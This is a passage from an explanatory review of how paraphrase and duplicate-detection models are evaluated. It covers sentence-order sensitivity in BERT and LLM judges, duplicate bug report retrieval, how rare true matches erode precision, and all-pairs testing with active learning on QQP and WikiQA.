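Chen and colleagues looked for signs that models with good pointwise scores have faults that would matter in a search. They ran two simple tests on the BERT models whose benchmark scores appear in the first section. In one, they swapped the two sentences of each pair and counted how often the answer changed. In the other, they paired each sentence with itself and counted how often BERT labeled the pair as not a paraphrase. The last two rows of the table come from a third test, described below.

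| Share of pairs (%) | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | QQP and PAWS, after training on both | MRPC | Twitter URL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes after a swap | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Identical sentences rejected | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase scores above identical pair | 30.5 | 41.9 | 21.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Non-paraphrase scores above identical pair | 0.97 | 43.2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.03 |

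Swapping the two sentences can change BERT's answer because a cross-encoder reads them as one sequence, and reversing their order changes that sequence. The bag-of-words model never made either error and could not have, because its cosine score ignores the order of the two sentences and is always 1 for identical ones. A program that accepts every pair would also pass both tests, so although they can expose a fault in a model, passing them is not evidence that it understands the sentences.

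Swapping the sentences explains only part of BERT's errors, and BERT could still make most of them even if swapping never changed its answers. If order doesn't affect whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT must be wrong in one order whenever its answer flips. On MRPC, where 8.5% of the pairs flip, this accounts for about 4.2 percentage points of the average error over both orders, compared with an error of 16.4% in the original order. On QQP, the flips account for about 1.9 points, compared with an error of 9.9%.

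RoBERTa changed its answer on about 4.7% of QQP pairs, slightly more often than BERT, but rejected less than 1% of pairs of identical sentences. Chen and colleagues suspect that joining the sentences into one input encourages a model to treat paraphrase as a relation with a direction. They also found tweets that appear almost a hundred times as the first sentence of a pair, which may teach a model to treat the first position differently. Repetition can't be the whole cause, since MRPC has the highest rate of changed answers and most of its sentences appear only once.

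On QQP, training BERT on every pair in both orders cut the flips by about half. Adding identical pairs to the training data made BERT accept every identical pair, but this repair may only teach the model to recognise exact copies.

Other researchers have changed the training objective instead. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) dealt with natural language inference, where a contradictory pair should stay contradictory when the sentences are swapped. When BERT labelled a pair contradictory, its label for the swapped pair was inconsistent about 60% of the time. Penalising inconsistencies in training removed nearly all of them. *Striking a Balance* (2022) applied a similar penalty to paraphrases. BERT and RoBERTa then gave more similar scores to the two orders on QQP, PAWS and MRPC, with no significant loss of accuracy. The penalty hurt performance on tasks where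 order matters, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

A developer who can't retrain a model can run it in both orders and average the two scores:

f′(a, b) = (f(a, b) + f(b, a)) / 2

The result is the same whichever sentence comes first, at twice the computing cost. Averaging makes the answers consistent but not necessarily right.

### Do random sentences outrank exact copies?

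According to the 2020 paper, BERT may give a randomly selected sentence a higher score than an exact copy of the query. If this were common, a search could return an unrelated text ahead of a perfect match. For each labelled pair, Chen and colleagues compared BERT's score for the two different sentences with its score for the first sentence paired with itself. The last two rows of the table show their measurements.

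The "random" sentences therefore came from the labelled pairs, not the whole collection. The large figure for QQP, 30.5%, is for pairs labelled as paraphrases, and a search that ranked a true paraphrase above an exact copy would still return a good match. The figure for pairs labelled as non-paraphrases is 0.97%. Many of these pairs are related questions that Quora added as difficult negatives, so the figure for unrelated sentences is probably lower.

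The exception is PAWS, where BERT trained on QQP scored 43.2% of non-paraphrases and 41.9% of paraphrases above an identical pair. It could barely tell the three kinds of pair apart, which is consistent with it accepting nearly 90% of both paraphrases and non-paraphrases there. The alarming form of the claim therefore holds for sentences with scrambled words, but not for ordinary QQP negatives.

Search also depends on whether a true paraphrase of the query scores higher than the many non-paraphrases in a collection. Chen and colleagues never ranked a set of candidates or compared models by how well they rank. They call their work a first step, and their tests do show that BERT's scores can behave oddly. Finding out whether a model with a better pointwise score finds fewer of the right matches would require experiments that run an actual search.

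### Order effects in language models

Input order also affects newer language models. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the two sentences in each of MRPC's 1,725 test pairs were equivalent, then swapped the sentences and asked again. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.65 to 0.66.

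We can't tell from these small changes how many answers flipped. If 50 answers change from right to wrong and 50 similar ones change from wrong to right, F1 stays the same. Guan and colleagues report only overall scores, so their results can't be compared with BERT's 8.5%.

Reversing the order of two texts changes a model's verdict much more often when the model has to choose between them, as in pairwise ranking. Most of the evidence comes from models that judge which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times on between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports rates of 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one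 dataset of long texts and 78.7% for GPT-4o mini on another.

Other results from 2026 look far better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the text shown first. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested, but found it in every "typed decision model", a cheaper kind of judge that returns a verdict without an explanation.

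Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose a judge picks whichever text comes first in both orders on 20% of pairs, and whichever comes second in both orders on another 20%. The two preferences cancel out, so its position bias is zero, but its verdict flips on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped. The difficulty of the pairs matters too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested models on which of two texts is easier for students and found that the inconsistent verdicts were mostly on texts that teachers had ranked close together.

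The leading candidates in a search also tend to be close to each other, so a language model choosing between them is likely to change its answer when their order is swapped more often than an average over all pairs suggests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* recommends asking in both orders when using typed decision models. A developer could do the same with a language model to find out whether it needs both orders for a particular collection.

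### A realistic test with bug reports

Software engineering researchers have used duplicate bug reports to run the kind of search experiment that the 2020 paper lacked. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows users similar reports as they type a title. Microsoft's code editor VSCode has had a bot that posts up to five possible duplicates after a user submits a report. In both cases, a person looks through a ranked list.

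Researchers have tested some tools for detecting duplicate bug reports on isolated pairs of reports. The developers of a tool called SABD objected that this greatly overestimates performance, because every earlier report is a possible match for a new one, so a real search involves far more non-matching pairs than the test does. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated this objection in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* and therefore made every tool rank candidates, including HINDBR and DC-CNN, which earlier papers had tested as pair classifiers. For those two, they paired each new report with every candidate and sorted the candidates by the predicted probability of a match.

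Zhang, Han and colleagues used reports from 2018 to 2020 from six projects on three tracking systems: Eclipse and Mozilla on Bugzilla, Hadoop and Spark on Jira, and Kibana and VSCode on GitHub. Many earlier studies had used Bugzilla reports from 1998 to 2014. When the researchers compared three tools on old and recent data, the results differed significantly in five of six comparisons. Results also varied between tracking systems. The number of recent reports per project ranged from 9,579 for Spark to 193,587 for Mozilla. The researchers trained the tools on the first two years of each project's data and tested them on the third, with the preceding year's reports as candidates.

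The measure is recall in the top ten. Let m be the number of new reports that have a duplicate, and let n_k be the number for which the tool puts a duplicate among its first k suggestions. Then

Recall at k = n_k / m

For example, suppose four new bug reports each have a duplicate, and a tool ranks the duplicate second for one report, fourth for another and eighth for a third, but misses it for the last. Recall at 1 is 0, recall at 5 is 50% (2/4), and recall at 10 is 75% (3/4). Reports of the same bug count as one suggestion, ranked by the highest-scoring report among them, so a bug with 50 reports can't fill the list. The researchers stop at ten because few developers look further. In a survey on a related tool for locating faults, about 98% of respondents said they wouldn't check more than ten suggestions.

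### An older method wins

The best tool overall was REP, a search method about ten years old. It scores a stored report d against a new report q with a weighted sum of seven features:

REP(d, q) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

The first two features measure how many words and word pairs the reports share, with more weight for rare ones. Sharing the word "error" is weak evidence of a duplicate because it may occur in thousands of reports, while the name of an obscure component can almost identify a bug. Three more features are 1 if the reports name the same product, component or type of issue, and 0 otherwise. The last two are 1/(1 + the difference) for priority and software version, so reports whose versions differ by two get 1/3. REP has only 19 adjustable parameters, which are fitted to sets of three reports (a new one, a duplicate and a non-duplicate), so its training is pairwise in the sense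 above.

Averaged over the six projects, REP's recall in the top ten was 22.3% higher than that of SABD, a neural network and the strongest of the newer tools. REP was clearly better on the four smaller projects, but the tools were about equal on Mozilla, and SABD was 9% better on VSCode. Mozilla and VSCode have the most reports, and Zhang, Han and colleagues conclude that neural networks need that much data. SABD had 9,008 duplicate pairs to learn from on VSCode and only 328 on Hadoop.

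Mozilla's own search, which simply looks for reports containing words from the new title, also found more duplicates than the neural networks HINDBR and DC-CNN on all six projects, and more than a third network, Siamese Pair, on four. It did about as well as SABD on three. The research method REP still improved on it, with recall in the top ten between 22.1% and 62.7% higher, depending on the project. On reports for which the VSCode bot had made a suggestion, REP and SABD also beat the bot in the top five, the better of them by 9.8%.

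The failure of HINDBR and DC-CNN supports the case against pair tests, but several things changed at once. The data were newer and came from other tracking systems, and some projects had small training sets. REP and SABD differ in their features as well as in how they learn, so REP's better results don't show that pairwise training is better than pointwise training. The experiment does show that a developer who picked the newest neural network without first testing it in an actual search would often have chosen a worse tool than a ten-year-old formula.

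REP was also faster, taking 0.25 seconds per new report on Mozilla, compared with 12.6 seconds for SABD and 16.6 for DC-CNN. A user who is still typing a title won't wait that long. The researchers suggest using a fast method to discard unlikely candidates and a slower model to compare the rest.

Even the best tools missed many duplicates, and their recall in the top five was only 40% to 60%. Zhang, Han and colleagues examined 50 reports that the three leading tools had missed. Some had very short descriptions, and others mixed ordinary sentences with code and logs. In one VSCode pair, the first report described something that "overlaps" and the second a program that "loads them twice"; only the screenshots showed that it was the same bug. Other pairs described different failures with a common cause. Duplicate bug reports are therefore not always paraphrases, so no comparison of meanings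 could find them all.

The test is not fully realistic either. Its one-year limit on candidates leaves out duplicates that arrive much later than the original. *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches* (2017) had already criticised evaluations that assume duplicates arrive soon, but the researchers kept the limit because earlier work had found similar results with one year and with three. Recall in the top ten also ignores new reports that have no duplicate, which were about nine in ten or more in every project, so it doesn't measure how many useless suggestions a tool makes.

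### Simple search methods elsewhere

Word matching still competes with some neural models in newer tests. BM25, a standard search formula that REP extends, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *SABER-Math* (2026) tested whether search systems could find a reworded version of a mathematical query among 71,000 documents. The best systems put it at a median rank of 2. BM25's median rank was 436, ahead of neural models such as Multilingual-E5-Large at 913 and Text-Embedding-3-Small at 2,729. Users would not read as far as position 436, so BM25 was not useful for this task even though it beat those models.

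All the neural models that BM25 beat here had scored higher than BM25 on the paper's main benchmark, which measures how relevant the top ten results are. The two rankings agreed closely across 35 models, with a correlation of 0.96, but the main benchmark would still have misled someone choosing between BM25 and one of these neural models for finding duplicates. The main benchmark also tests ranking, but it ranks by relevance, and a document can be relevant to a problem without restating it.

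Adding a more complex model to a simple search can also make the results worse. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested 1,656 queries about research on the amoeba Dictyostelium. It scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the right paper (0.5 for second place), or 0 if that paper wasn't in the top ten, and then averaged the scores.

| Search method | Average of 1/rank |
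|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.593 |
| BM25, re-sorted by a small general cross-encoder | 0.541 |
| BM25 and vector search combined | 0.568 |
| Re-sorted by a biomedical cross-encoder | 0.650 |
| Re-sorted by a cross-encoder built on a language model | 0.707 |

The small cross-encoder lowered the score by five points and the largest raised it by 11. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) matched social media posts to the papers they mention, and found that a cross-encoder that had raised the score on the development data lowered it by 1.55 points on the test data. Re-sorting the results with a language model raised the score on both. Together with a better first search, it raised the test score from 0.50 for BM25 to 0.64.

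### Language models and duplicate bugs

Asking a language model about every stored report is slow and expensive, and the model judges each candidate without seeing the others. For both reasons, Zhang, Irsan and colleagues (2023), in *CUPID*, instead have ChatGPT pick out keywords from reports that contain web addresses or technical identifiers. Their tool, Cupid, replaces the text of those reports with the keywords and passes the edited reports to REP. The table gives recall in the top ten on the three smallest projects from the 2022 study.

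| Recall in the top ten (%) | Duplicates tested | Siamese Pair | SABD | REP | Cupid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 81 | 12.1 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Hadoop | 92 | 9.3 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| Kibana | 184 | 9.2 | 55.5 | 62.0 | 65.4 |

Cupid's recall is 5% to 8% higher than REP's. In total, it found about 13 more of the 357 duplicates, a modest gain on a small sample. On Spark, keywords chosen by a simple word-frequency formula put the right bug first 38.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ChatGPT's keywords, although ChatGPT's were better over the top ten. REP is still a reference point, and *Multi-CoLoR* (2026), on software problems at the chip maker AMD, describes REP's retrieval as strong with minimal computation.

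Bi-encoders have done less well on bug reports than their reputation suggests. *Evaluating Fine-tuning Approaches for Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Rosane, Einer and colleagues, 2025) tested a popular bi-encoder on reports from OpenOffice, Firefox, Eclipse and NetBeans. On average, its top five suggestions included 37% to 42% of a report's known duplicates. (This measure is stricter than the earlier one, which requires finding only one duplicate.) Further training on 94,148 sets of three reports raised the figures by one or two percentage points. The gain may understate what training can do, because the researchers used a learning rate 2,000 times lower than the software's default and random non-duplicates, which gave the model little practice with difficult cases. However, a learning rate 20 times higher than theirs made the results worse.

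A tool called Bugle uses the same bi-encoder. According to Rosane and colleagues, an earlier study at a company found that Bugle retrieved duplicates with an accuracy of 94.4%, although testers disagreed with 38.9% of its recommendations. That accuracy did not carry over to public reports, where Bugle retrieved only 13% of the correct duplicates for Firefox and 35% for Eclipse.

Some recent work still treats the task as a yes-or-no decision. *Automated Duplicate Bug Report Detection in Large Open Bug Repositories* (2025) replaces the list of top candidates with a threshold and reports accuracies from the high 70s to the low 90s on Eclipse data. *SPRINT* (2025), a tool for GitHub, uses a pair classifier to compare each new issue with every stored one. A system that closes duplicates automatically does need a yes-or-no decision, but an accuracy of 90% on selected pairs doesn't show how often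 the right report would appear in a list of ten.

The same problem affects a related task, linking a reported issue to the code change that fixed it. Huang, Widyasari and colleagues point out in *Back to the Basics* (2025) that a large repository contains many plausible but unrelated changes, which the usual tests leave out. In their more realistic test, they used a vector search and then re-sorted the results with a language model. This put the right change first 75.9% of the time, more than four times as often as the best earlier tool.

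Many newer systems for bug reports use the same two steps, a fast search followed by a language model's decision. *TianoForge* (2026) combines BM25 with vector search to find five candidates, and a language model then decides whether any is a duplicate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 100% on 75 reports, but none of them had a labelled duplicate, so a program that never reported one would also have scored 100%. The result shows that the model raised no false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many duplicates the system would find.

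*PROBE* (2026) gives better evidence that a current language model can judge single pairs well. The researchers needed to match bugs found by AI coding agents to bugs that developers had fixed. They used a filter that passes a pair to the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash if any of six simple similarity measures is high enough. In one check, the filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates. In another, the researchers switched it off and had the model judge all 17,177 pairs one at a time. The model reached 98.5% precision and recall, and accepted none of the 16,708 pairs that the filter would have removed. The bug descriptions included code excerpts, which many users' reports lack. With a judge this accurate, pointwise decisions may be good enough for a search, provided the first step finds the right candidate, because a duplicate that the filter discards never reaches the model.

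## Precision when true matches are rare

A model that judges single pairs accurately can still do badly in a search, because nearly all the pairs in a search are non-matches. Across millions of non-matches, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more wrong matches than there are right ones to find. A benchmark in which a third or half of the pairs are positive doesn't reveal this problem.

### From error rates to precision

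Let b be the base rate, the share of positive pairs among all the pairs a system judges. Let r be the model's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of negative pairs that it accepts. Out of N pairs, bN are positive, and the model accepts rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are negative, and the model accepts f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the positive share of everything it accepts, and N cancels:

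Precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula for rare events in general. As b approaches zero, so does precision, unless f shrinks with b. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this often-overlooked effect with the base-rate fallacy, which Bar-Hillel described in 1980.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 new questions and compares each with 100,000 stored ones, which makes 100 million pairs. Of these, 200 are duplicates, so b is one in 500,000. The model has 80% recall and raises one false alarm per 100,000 negative pairs.

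| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not a duplicate | about 1,000 | about 99,998,800 | 99,999,800 |

Of the roughly 1,160 pairs the model accepts, 160 are duplicates, a precision of 14%. On a balanced test with random negatives, the same model would have an accuracy of 90%, because it classifies 80% of the positives and nearly all of the negatives correctly. Its precision there would be almost 100%. If that test had 5,000 random negatives, there would be a 95% chance of no false alarms.

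Accuracy on the full set of pairs isn't useful either. The model makes 1,040 errors in 100 million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.999%. A program that always answers "no" makes only 200 errors, so it is more accurate.

For most of its matches to be right, the model's false positive rate must be below br, which here is one in 625,000. For 90% precision, the rate must be no higher than about one in 5.6 million. The requirement gets stricter as the collection grows. If the site had a million stored questions and still only 200 duplicates, the same model would raise 10,000 false alarms and its precision would fall to 1.6%.

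### Average precision

Precision depends on the threshold, so researchers often report average precision, which covers all thresholds. They sort the pairs by score and lower the threshold step by step. If Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall at step i, and R₀ = 0, then

AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ

Recall rises only at the ranks where a positive pair appears, so average precision is the average of the precisions at those ranks. If a list has three positives, ranked first, fourth and tenth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.60.

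If every negative in that list is replaced with ten similar ones, the positives rank 1st, 22nd and 73rd, and average precision falls to 0.38. AUC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, stays the same. For this reason, *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart disorder, warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different base rates. A perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate, so a low score means that some negatives rank above positives.

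AUC has the opposite weakness. With 8.5 billion negatives, a model with an AUC of 0.9999 would rank 850,000 negatives above each positive on average.

### Scoring every pair in Quora's data

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, tested how well models trained on QQP find duplicates among all possible pairs of questions. They divided QQP's questions into training, development and test groups, and kept questions that QQP had paired with each other in the same group. They then formed every possible pair within each group. The test group has 8.5 billion pairs, of which 43,413 are duplicates, or about one in 190,000.

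Nobody has labelled all 8.5 billion pairs, so Mussmann and colleagues inferred most of the labels. They took the transitive closure of QQP's duplicate labels, which means that if A and C both duplicate B, they also count as duplicates of each other. This raised the number of positives in the whole dataset from 149,263 to 228,548. They counted every other pair as a negative. Each question now occurs in the same number of pairs, so its frequency no longer helps predict the label, as it does in ordinary QQP.

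WikiQA, a dataset for deciding whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, also has an all-pairs version. The usual test pairs each question with sentences from an article that is probably relevant. The all-pairs version pairs each question with every sentence in the dataset, which gives 17 million pairs and 293 right answers, or one in 57,000.

Running a model on all the positives is easy, but running BERT on 8.5 billion pairs would take more than a year at the speed Reimers and Gurevych measured. Testing a random sample of negatives is faster but can miss rare errors. In an example from the paper, a model wrongly accepts one in a million of 10 billion negatives, or 10,000 in total. A random sample of a million negatives has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors, so the model could appear to make none.

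Mussmann and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which examines the likely errors more thoroughly and corrects for doing so. They picked out 12.8 million "nearby" negatives, whose questions had similar vectors in BERT before any fine-tuning, and ran the model on all of them. They ran it on only a random sample of the rest and scaled up the result:

False positives ≈ F_near + N_rest × (F_sample / n_sample)

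F_near is the number of errors among the nearby pairs, N_rest is the number of remaining negatives, and F_sample is the number of errors in a sample of n_sample of those negatives. The estimate is right on average, and it varies much less than an estimate from a purely random sample because the model makes errors more often on nearby pairs.

### Good on the benchmark, poor on all pairs

They trained four cross-encoders, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, on the original labelled pairs. The table gives averages over three training runs. Precision at 20% recall is the precision when the threshold is just low enough for the model to find a fifth of the positives. The usual WikiQA score measures how highly a model ranks the right sentences among those from the relevant article.

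| (%) | QQP accuracy, labelled pairs | QQP all pairs: precision at 20% recall | QQP all pairs: average precision | WikiQA, usual score | WikiQA all pairs: precision at 20% recall | WikiQA all pairs: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 79.9 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| XLNet | 83.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 84.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| ALBERT | 79.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 78.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

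The accuracies are lower than the usual 90% because the training set was smaller, the test questions were new to the models, and more of the test pairs were positive. On the standard split of QQP, the same RoBERTa setup scored 91.5%.

An average precision of 2.4% is thousands of times better than the roughly 0.0005% that a random ranking would score on QQP, but it is still too low to be useful for finding duplicates. When BERT had found a fifth of the duplicates, about 8,700, it had also accepted some 280,000 pairs that were not duplicates. About 97% of its matches were therefore wrong, even though it had correctly rejected 99.997% of the negatives.

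The model with the highest benchmark accuracy wasn't the best one for this task. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on the labelled pairs, but BERT had the highest average precision on all pairs. ALBERT had the lowest accuracy but the highest precision at 20% recall. These differences are small and come from only three runs per model, so they don't establish a reliable ranking of the four.

Some of BERT's errors were surprising. It confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?" It also matched a question about what the year 10000 will be like with one about India's 2,000-rupee notes and black money. On WikiQA, it labeled a sentence about the almonds or apricot pits in amaretto as an answer to "what is gravy made of?"

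Mussmann and colleagues attribute such errors to the training data. Most of QQP's negatives are questions on similar topics, so the models were trained on few unrelated pairs. Similar errors also occur in document search. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested rerankers, which re-sort the results of a first search and are usually cross-encoders. The paper's first version reports that rerankers frequently gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query.

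### Checking the inferred labels

Some pairs that Mussmann and colleagues counted as negatives are unlabelled duplicates. To estimate how many, they took their best cross-encoder run on the development questions, which had a precision of 8.2% at 20% recall, and hand-labelled 100 of its apparent false positives, 50 from the nearby pairs and 50 from the rest. The model was in fact wrong on 72% of the nearby sample and 92% of the other, which raised its estimated precision to 9.5%.

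Missing labels distort the scores of good models much more, because a strong model finds duplicates that the original labels missed, while a weak one mostly accepts pairs that are plainly different. A bi-encoder that Mussmann and colleagues trained on better data had a precision of 55.1% at the same recall. Out of every 100 pairs it accepted, 44.9 were therefore counted as false positives, but only 32% of those, or 14.4, were real errors. Leaving out the mislabelled pairs gives a revised precision of 55.1/(55.1 + 14.4) = 79.3%.

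The revised figures still underestimate precision, because the calculation drops the mislabelled pairs instead of counting them as correct matches. Counting them as correct would give precision of about 22% for the cross-encoder and 86% for the bi-encoder. These are rough estimates from a small number of hand labels, but the cross-encoder's matches are still mostly wrong and the bi-encoder's mostly right.

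The check didn't cover the pairs that transitive closure had added as positives, where one wrong label can spread through a chain. Habibullah and colleagues used the same kind of chaining for their real maths duplicates, which they tested by searching a full collection of 27,817 problems. They started with 754 matched pairs and ended with 661 groups covering 1,377 problems. They estimate that 85% to 90% of the pairs are right, after reading a sample of only 20 by hand. Their program found the pairs mainly by looking for shared formulas, so the test may favour models that match formulas.

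### Choosing the training pairs in rounds

Random pairs would teach a model about unrelated questions, but they contain almost no duplicates. Mussmann and colleagues instead used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the next pairs for people to label. Their method needs a bi-encoder, because the training questions form 38 billion pairs, too many to score one by one. The bi-encoder turns the cosine of two questions' vectors, u and v, into a probability that the questions are duplicates:

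p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w cos(u, v) + c))

The model learns w and c, with w always positive, so a higher cosine means a higher probability. The procedure works as follows:

1. Use BERT without further training to find the 2,048 pairs with the most similar vectors, and label them.
2. Train the bi-encoder on all the labelled pairs.
3. Compute a new vector for every question and use a fast search to find its 1,000 nearest neighbours.
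4. Among these neighbouring pairs, pick the ones whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain, and label them.
5. Return to step 2, labelling half as many pairs again in each new round.

After ten rounds, the model had 232,100 labelled pairs, compared with 257,421 in the original training data. Mussmann and colleagues simulated the labelling with labels they had inferred earlier instead of using human annotators, which let them compare several methods cheaply. In real use, people would have to judge many borderline pairs, and their labels would be less consistent.

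The table compares bi-encoders trained on different sets of pairs. For WikiQA, the procedure had four rounds and 16,640 labels.

| Training pairs | Duplicates among the QQP pairs | QQP average precision (%) | WikiQA average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Original labelled data | 124,625 | 15.4 | 2.2 |
| Most similar according to BERT before fine-tuning | 16,422 | 25.1 | 8.2 |
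| Most similar, updated in rounds | 103,181 | 32.4 | 15.1 |
| Least certain, updated in rounds | 87,594 | 32.5 | 20.1 |

Choosing pairs in rounds, as active learning does, also required fewer labels. On the development questions, active learning reached an average precision of 22.6% with 16,640 labelled pairs, while choosing all the pairs at once by similarity reached 21.9% with 232,100.

The improvement came from the choice of negatives, because the original data already contained every known duplicate in the training group. Mussmann and colleagues also trained the bi-encoder on all the known duplicates plus an equal number of random negatives, and it scored 22.2% on QQP, ten points below active learning. Pairs near the model's decision boundary therefore made better negatives than random pairs or the related questions in QQP.

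### Data or architecture?

The type of model and the training pairs both changed between the 2.4% and 32.5% results on QQP. Mussmann and colleagues also trained the BERT cross-encoder on several of the new datasets, which helps separate the effects of the two changes.

| QQP average precision (%) | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original labelled data | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| Most similar according to BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 25.1 |
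| Least certain, updated in rounds | 8.9 | 32.5 |
| Random duplicates and random negatives | 16.4 | 19.0 |

On the original data, switching to the bi-encoder raised the score by 13 points, and active learning then added another 17. With the cross-encoder, active learning added only 6.5 points. Because the effect of the data depends on the model, the total gain can't be divided into separate contributions from the model and the data.

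The cross-encoder did best with random negatives. This is probably because the bi-encoder had chosen the active-learning pairs from among fairly similar questions, so the cross-encoder still saw few unrelated ones. The bi-encoder needs less practice with unrelated pairs. Even after training on random pairs with only one duplicate among them, it scored 2.8%, more than any of the four cross-encoders trained on the original data. Mussmann and colleagues suspect that comparing vectors by cosine helps it to generalise to unrelated questions. (The last row isn't a practical method, because it requires knowing all the duplicates before labelling starts.)

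On WikiQA, the architecture made almost no difference by itself. With the original training data, the bi-encoder scored 2.2% and the cross-encoder 2.4%. Active learning raised the bi-encoder's score to 20.1%. Switching to a bi-encoder is therefore unlikely to fix the problem without better training pairs.

### Newer bi-encoders

Training on many negatives is now common practice. *Quora Duplicate Questions*, a page in the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, describes a method that needs only duplicate pairs. For each question, it treats questions from the other pairs in the batch as negatives. With a batch of 350 pairs, the model must find each question's one duplicate among 350 candidates. A few of the negatives may be duplicates, but two random questions rarely are.

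The library also includes an all-pairs test, which compares every sentence in a collection with the others and keeps the 100 closest for each. In an example from Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation*, a general-purpose bi-encoder has an accuracy of 81.6% and an average precision of 76.0% on 1,000 labelled Quora pairs, but its average precision in the all-pairs test is 56.5%. At the threshold with the best F1, it finds 59% of the duplicates, and nearly half of its matches are wrong. These results are far better than those of the 2020 cross-encoders, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the collections differ.

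A model can improve on labelled pairs without improving on all pairs. Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/stsb-distilbert-base* includes the training log of a bi-encoder trained on QQP's labelled duplicates and non-duplicates. Over the first 250 training steps, its average precision on labelled pairs rose from 0.73 to 0.83, but its average precision at finding duplicates among all pairs fell from 0.42 to 0.41. Further training improved both, to 0.89 and 0.53.

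### When a search picks the candidates first

The main objection to all-pairs evaluation is that real systems don't run a slow model, such as a cross-encoder, on every pair. A fast search first finds perhaps ten candidates for each query, and the cross-encoder scores only those. BERT's error of matching a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty wouldn't matter if the search never paired them.

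This is largely right about the cross-encoder results. Mussmann and colleagues' manual check lets us roughly estimate the effect. For the run whose precision they revised to 9.5%, the error rates of 72% and 92% fit that revision only if about two-thirds of the apparent false positives lay outside the nearby pairs. A first search that kept only nearby pairs, about 100 per question, would have removed those errors. If it lost no duplicates, precision would have risen from 9.5% to about 26%, a large improvement, but most of the matches would still have been wrong.

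Jacob and colleagues gave rerankers more and more documents from a strong first search. The results improved at first, but the gains shrank, and adding documents could eventually make the results worse. Limiting the number of candidates therefore keeps a cross-encoder from scoring pairs it handles badly, as well as saving time.

But true matches remain rare among the candidates. Suppose the site with 1,000 new questions retrieves ten candidates for each, and the search finds 190 of the 200 duplicates. The base rate rises from one in 500,000 to about one in 53, but the 9,810 negatives are much harder to classify because the search picked them for their similarity to the query. If the model accepts 80% of the duplicates and 8% of the negatives, roughly the false positive rate that BERT's 2020 scores on QQP imply, it finds 152 duplicates and raises 785 false alarms. Its precision is 16%, hardly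 better than in the first example. A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate below 0.2% on these pairs.

The search can also miss matches that later steps cannot recover. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) examines links between related companies among 114,230 organisations, which form 6.5 billion pairs. For 93.2% of the links between companies whose names share no distinctive word, none of the search methods tested, including ones based on meaning, proposed the right pair. A test that supplies the pairs would not measure these misses, so an evaluation of the whole system has to count duplicates that the search missed.

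A model can be very good at finding duplicates in a search but poor at deciding which matches to accept. Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformer based on sentence-transformers/stsb-distilbert-base*, a second model card with the same title, describes a bi-encoder trained with other questions in the batch as negatives. The model ranked a duplicate first for 96.5% of queries, nearly all of which had one in the collection. When it used a single threshold to pick out duplicates from all the pairs, its precision was 52% at a recall of 56%. The search result matters to a site that shows users a list of suggestions, while the threshold result is more relevant to a site that merges questions automatically.

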